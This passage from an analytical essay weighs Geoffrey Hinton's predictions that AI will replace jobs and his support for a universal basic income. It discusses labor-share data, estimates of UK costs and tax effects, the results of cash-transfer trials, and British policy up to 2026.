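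Most of the fall in the labor share happened before generative AI came into use, so generative AI can't explain it. The share was above 60% around 2000 and dropped sharply over the following decade. Economists have blamed competition from imports, the growth of a few very profitable companies that employ relatively few people, weaker unions and earlier kinds of automation. The measure also counts the replacement of worn-out equipment as part of output, so the share can fall when companies buy more computers that need replacing every few years, even if owners end up no richer.

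The profits that clearly come from AI don't yet look like savings on wages either. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, Xinhua reported in November 2026 (*Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*), and about 93% of its revenue came from data centers. Nvidia is making that money because other companies are building AI, and some of them, such as Anthropic, still lose money. Its profits may make its shareholders much richer, which is part of what Hinton predicted, but he expects the money to come from replacing workers, and much of it is coming from investors. Economists could test his claim better by checking whether labor's share of income falls fastest in the industries that use AI most, such as customer support and software.

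### What he predicted for 2026

On December 28, 2025, CNN's Jake Tapper asked Hinton what would happen in 2026. According to the transcript in Sozai's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns AI has ‘progres…*, Hinton said, "We're going to see it having the capabilities to replace many, many jobs." He said AI was "already able" to replace jobs in call centers and was "going to be able" to replace many others. Some of the press reported his answer as a forecast of job losses. Alleyne (2025) wrote in *A Stark Warning* that he had predicted millions of jobs could disappear by 2026, though he had given no number.

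The 4.0% unemployment rate doesn't prove Hinton wrong, because he was predicting what AI would be able to do. The rate is also weak support for his prediction, because he didn't specify which jobs or how many. He said AI could already do call-center work in 2025, but that industry has shrunk only slightly.

He was more specific about software. He said the length of the coding tasks that AI can do, measured by how long they would take a person, doubles about every seven months and had gone from a minute to about an hour. Ma paraphrased this as a claim about speed, that AI does in minutes what used to take an hour. Hinton predicted that in a few years AI would handle projects that are months long, and "very few people" would be needed. A working month is about 160 hours, so going from one-hour tasks to month-long ones takes a little over seven doublings, or more than four years at his rate.

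In 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot assistant, more than 800,000 lines of code, in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that the engineer who led the work, with a team in support, thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, one and a half times the $80,000 for a worker in the illustration above. Rewrites suit AI unusually well because the old program provides a detailed specification and a way to check the new one. It is also hard to tell how many engineers the AI replaced, since GitHub might never have paid a team to spend two years on the job.

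## His advice on universal basic income and the case for and against it

If AI moves income from workers to owners, as Hinton expects, a government could tax part of the gain and pay it back to the public, for instance through a universal basic income. In May 2024, Hinton told the BBC program *Newsnight* that people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had "advised them that universal basic income was a good idea." His reason, as Islam reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says universal basic income is a good idea*, was that AI would create wealth but the money would go to the rich instead of the workers who had been replaced. A government spokesman replied that there were "no plans to introduce a universal basic income."

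Islam's report doesn't identify the people Hinton advised, or say when he advised them or how large a payment he had in mind. "People in Downing Street" could mean Rishi Sunak, who was then prime minister, or a junior adviser, and a payment of £20 a week would be a very different policy from one of £300. The report opens by saying the government will have to establish a UBI, which is a stronger claim than the words it quotes from Hinton.

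His reason supports redistribution in general, but it doesn't show that a UBI is better than a larger unemployment benefit. The owner of an AI company would receive a UBI too, so most of the reduction in the gap between rich and poor would come from the taxes that pay for it.

Rogelberg's *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional* (2026) reports a more specific argument from Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania. Nobody knows how many people will lose jobs to AI or how long they will be out of work, and American unemployment insurance depends on a record of earlier employment that many young people lack. In Britain, Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, is closed to anyone with more than £16,000 in savings. A dismissed paralegal with £20,000 in the bank can usually claim a different benefit for six months, and then gets nothing until she has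 spent some of her savings, whereas she would receive a UBI throughout.

### Whether a UBI would protect people's dignity

Some press accounts from 2025 give the impression that Hinton had lost enthusiasm for a UBI. In September he told the Financial Times that a UBI "won't deal with human dignity." Ma wrote that Hinton was dismissing a proposal by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI is Going to Create Massive Unemployment, Warns AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton* contrasted the remark with Hinton's advice to the British government.

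But he had already raised the objection on *Newsnight*. *‘Pipe Dreams’ … the future of work*, in the newsletter polymathmind, quotes him as saying there that he "certainly" believed in a UBI but didn't think it was enough. It would let people eat and pay the rent, he said, but "it doesn't solve the self-respect problem." He gave Steven Bartlett the same answer in June 2025, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He called a UBI "a good start" because it stops people starving, but said that for many people dignity is tied to their job. His position hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, though headlines quoted first one half of it and then the other.

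Hinton told Bartlett that offering people the same money "just to sit around" would hurt their dignity. Sitting around describes unemployment better than it describes a UBI, which people keep when they find work. A call-center worker replaced by software loses her job whether or not the government then sends her money. So the objection is a reason to do more than pay a UBI, not to withhold one.

There is good evidence that unemployment hurts people in ways that money doesn't fix. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed the same Germans over several years for *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), and found that losing a job reduced life satisfaction by far more than the lost income could explain. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their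 daily lives hardly changed. The researchers argue that this is because nobody expects a retired person to work.

This second result supports Hinton's claim about identity, but it also suggests that the harm depends on what other people expect. If AI left a third of adults without work, being jobless might carry less shame than it does now. But that change could take a generation, so it would do little to help the first people who lose their jobs.

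### What it would cost

Paying £100 a week to 55 million British adults would cost £286 billion a year. The Department for Work and Pensions forecast that social security in Great Britain, including the state pension, would cost about £316 billion in 2025–26. Income tax brings in a little over £300 billion, so funding the whole UBI from income tax would mean nearly doubling it. In three months, this UBI would cost as much as the £70 billion spent over about 19 months on the furlough scheme, which covered the wages of 11.7 million jobs at various times during the pandemic.

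Supporters can fairly reply that the gross figure exaggerates the burden. Big Issue's *Could Andy Burnham introduce a universal basic income?* (2026) explains that a UBI would use the tax system to take the money back from people on higher incomes. Someone who receives £5,200 a year and pays £5,200 more in tax costs the government nothing. The government could also reduce existing payments. Here is a rough version of the sum, using about 13 million state pensioners and 39 million income-tax payers:

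| | £ billion a year |
|---|---|
| £100 a week for 55 million adults | 286 |
| Reduce each state pension by £100 a week | −68 |
| Abolish the tax-free personal allowance (worth £2,514 a year at the basic rate) | −98 |
| Still to find | 120 |

A typical basic-rate taxpayer of working age would gain about £2,700 a year, but pensioners would lose. Someone living on a state pension of £12,000 a year pays no income tax now. The UBI would replace £5,200 of that pension and the other £6,800 would become taxable, leaving them £1,360 a year worse off. The table leaves out the tax that people like this would start to pay, so the real gap would be somewhat smaller than £120 billion, but still roughly as much as the country collects in corporation tax. The government could cover some of the gap by counting the UBI against Universal Credit, but a single unemployed person over 25, who already gets about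 £98 a week from Universal Credit before any help with rent, would then be only £2 a week better off. Most of the new money would go to people who have jobs or don't qualify for benefits. This is the strongest form of the critics' complaint, which Islam also reported, that a UBI could be extremely expensive without necessarily doing much about poverty.

A payment of £100 a week also falls well short of Hinton's standard, since it would not cover food and rent in most of Britain. Campaigners for a small English trial proposed £1,600 a month. Polymathmind multiplies that by 28 million households to get over half a trillion pounds a year. Paying it to each adult, as a UBI normally would, comes to £1.06 trillion a year, roughly a third of GDP. No plausible rise in today's taxes would cover that, so it would require the sort of growth that AI optimists predict and a government able to tax that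 growth.

### Taxing the gains from AI

Hinton didn't tell Bartlett how to pay for a UBI, and Islam's report of the *Newsnight* interview doesn't mention a funding plan either. The job losses he forecasts would make a UBI harder to fund, because governments raise much of their money by taxing wages. In September 2026 the former Cabinet minister Darren Jones warned that AI could cut tax revenue and raise welfare costs at the same time, according to International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026).

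Consider a British office worker who earns £35,000. She pays about £6,280 a year in income tax and national insurance, a payroll tax, and her employer pays another £4,500 in national insurance, so the Treasury receives £10,780. Now suppose the company replaces her with software that costs £10,000 a year. It saves £39,500 on her pay and its own national insurance, and its profit rises by £29,500. Corporation tax at 25% takes £7,375 of that. The Treasury is about £3,400 a year worse off, before it pays her any benefits. (This leaves out pension contributions and the tax that shareholders pay on dividends.)

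The loss could be much larger. If competition forces the company to pass the whole saving on to customers, its profit doesn't rise, and the Treasury loses most of the £10,780. The Treasury would get some back in value-added tax when customers spend what they saved. But if a public body like the health service replaces a worker, the government keeps the salary.

Britain may also be unable to tax the £10,000 for the software. Companies generally pay tax on their profits where they have staff, offices and intellectual property, and often not where they only have customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American. Britain's digital services tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, but it raises less than £1 billion a year. If the government extended the tax to AI, and British customers spent £50 billion a year on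 AI, it would raise another £1 billion a year.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that governments could fund a UBI by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, quotes his view that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity." Unlike a tax on profits, a capital gains tax can raise money when investors make fortunes selling shares in an AI company that has yet to earn a profit. But a British capital gains tax falls mainly on British residents, and many shareholders in American AI companies live elsewhere, so Amodei's plan suits the United States much better than Britain, the country Hinton was advising.

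### What cash trials found

Altman helped finance the largest recent American trial, run by the nonprofit OpenResearch. It enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois, and gave them either $1,000 or $50 a month, as TechSpot reported before the results came out. A lottery assigned 1,000 people to the larger payment and 2,000 to the smaller one, as a control group. The payments ran for three years, from late 2020 to late 2023.

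Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the results on work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). Compared with the control group, people who received the $1,000 payments were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. A later revision of the paper put the drop in employment at 3.9 points and the lost income at about $2,000. Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, so they were still more than $9,000 ahead. They spent much of their extra time on leisure, and they didn't find better jobs. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement faded in the second.

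The German trial, *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, found no reduction in work. A charity funded by donations paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021, and researchers at the German Institute for Economic Research compared them with about 1,580 people who didn't get the money. Everyone in both groups was aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had a middling income at the start. The results, published in April 2025, showed that both groups worked about 40 hours a week on average. The recipients changed jobs more often, were more satisfied with their work and lives, and saved a large share of the money.

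With only 122 recipients, the German trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the American one. If working hours in both groups had a standard deviation of ten hours, the margin of error on the difference would be almost two hours either way. The German recipients also started out better off than many of the Americans. Together, the trials suggest that a modest unconditional payment leads people to work slightly less or about the same. They don't support the fear that most people would stop working.

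Neither trial can show what a UBI would do in the world Hinton predicts. Both measured whether people choose to work less when jobs are available, and American employers were rehiring after the pandemic for most of that time. In his scenario, people who want work can't find it. The American drop in employment might help there, because someone who leaves a scarce job opens it to somebody else. The German gains in well-being came largely among people who had jobs, so they are weak evidence about his dignity objection.

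A trial also can't test the taxes that would fund a basic income, since outside donors provide the money. It can't show what would happen to rents if every tenant in a city had more to spend. And people who know the payments will stop after three years have good reason to keep their jobs.

Finland's 2017–2018 trial came closer to Hinton's case, because all 2,000 recipients were unemployed when it began. They received €560 a month and kept it if they found work. In the main comparison year they worked about six days more than the control group, and they reported better well-being. But they were looking for work in an economy that was creating jobs.

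### Whether the payments would last

Marinescu supports the idea of a UBI but worries that people who get rich from AI might not keep paying for it. They may later ask why they should pay for "all these people's problems," she told Rogelberg. She pointed out that nobody knows yet exactly who will win and lose. That is an argument for passing a UBI law early, while people who may later get rich might still want it as insurance. She also noted that taxing the companies that benefit from AI would slow its adoption, which would give workers more time to find other jobs.

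Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, takes this worry further in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025), arguing that a job makes people secure because someone depends on them. People who only receive money lack that protection, and a government that runs short can "cut off the spigot." Her objection that people without work would lose power is more serious than Hinton's about how they would see themselves, because people may learn to live without the status of a job but can't live without the money.

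Pensioners are a partial counterexample to Bryson's argument. Few of them work, yet British governments rarely dare to cut the state pension, because pensioners vote. A UBI would have even more recipients, and they would keep their votes even if they lost their jobs.

Altman now favors giving citizens ownership of part of what AI earns. In a May 2026 interview, he said that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough and argued for public wealth funds or a share of computing power, according to Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*. Similarly, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a state fund built on oil money. Such a dividend can still be cut, as it was in 2016, when the governor, facing a large deficit, reduced it by about half, to $1,022. A dividend also arrives whether or not people work, so it does little for the dignity that Hinton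 has in mind, though some people may find it easier to accept than a benefit.

A job guarantee addresses Hinton's concern more directly. In 2020 the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl began offering a paid job to every resident who had been unemployed for more than a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the program in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2022) and found that participants gained social status, contact with other people and a sense of purpose, as well as income and security. But it is hard to find work that AI can't do better. If the health service paid Hinton's niece to write letters by hand while a chatbot could do it in seconds, she would know that the job existed for her benefit. Care work and repairs would be more convincing, at least until robots improve.

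### British policy since 2024

A year after the change of government in July 2024, the Department for Work and Pensions told Parliament that it was not considering a UBI as an alternative social security system (Parallel Parliament, *Basic Income*, 2025).

Jason Stockwood, the investment minister, sounded more open in January 2026. He told the Financial Times that "some sort of UBI," along with lifelong learning, could help people in industries that AI wipes out. When asked, he said people in government were "definitely talking about it." Rogelberg took this to mean that the government was weighing a UBI, but Eastern Eye's *UK may consider universal basic income as AI disrupts jobs* (2026) noted that it was not official policy. Stockwood's role doesn't include running the benefits system, and he gave no amount or date. Before he joined the government, he had suggested taxing technology companies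 to pay for a UBI.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, pledged as mayor of Greater Manchester to test a guaranteed basic income there. Rafferty and Macdougall (2022) thought such a trial would be timely but found it unclear who would pay, and suggested crowdfunding or wealthy benefactors if central government didn't help. Burnham now leads that government, but before taking office he recommitted himself to Labour's pledge not to raise income tax, value-added tax or national insurance during this parliament, as Newswav's *Andy Burnham looks set to become the next prime minister* reported. Those three taxes bring in more than half of the government's revenue, and abolishing the personal allowance, as in the table above, would break the pledge.

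The UK government's plans for workers who lose their jobs to AI are mostly about training. When the Labour MP Afzal Khan asked what it was doing about the risk, its reply of September 8, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), listed a new AI Economics Institute to study the effects, free AI courses for every adult, and a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030. The reply didn't mention a UBI, but it did include placements under the Jobs Guarantee, which offers temporary paid work to young people who have been unemployed for a long time. These placements partly address Hinton's concern about dignity, but they are temporary and open only to young people.
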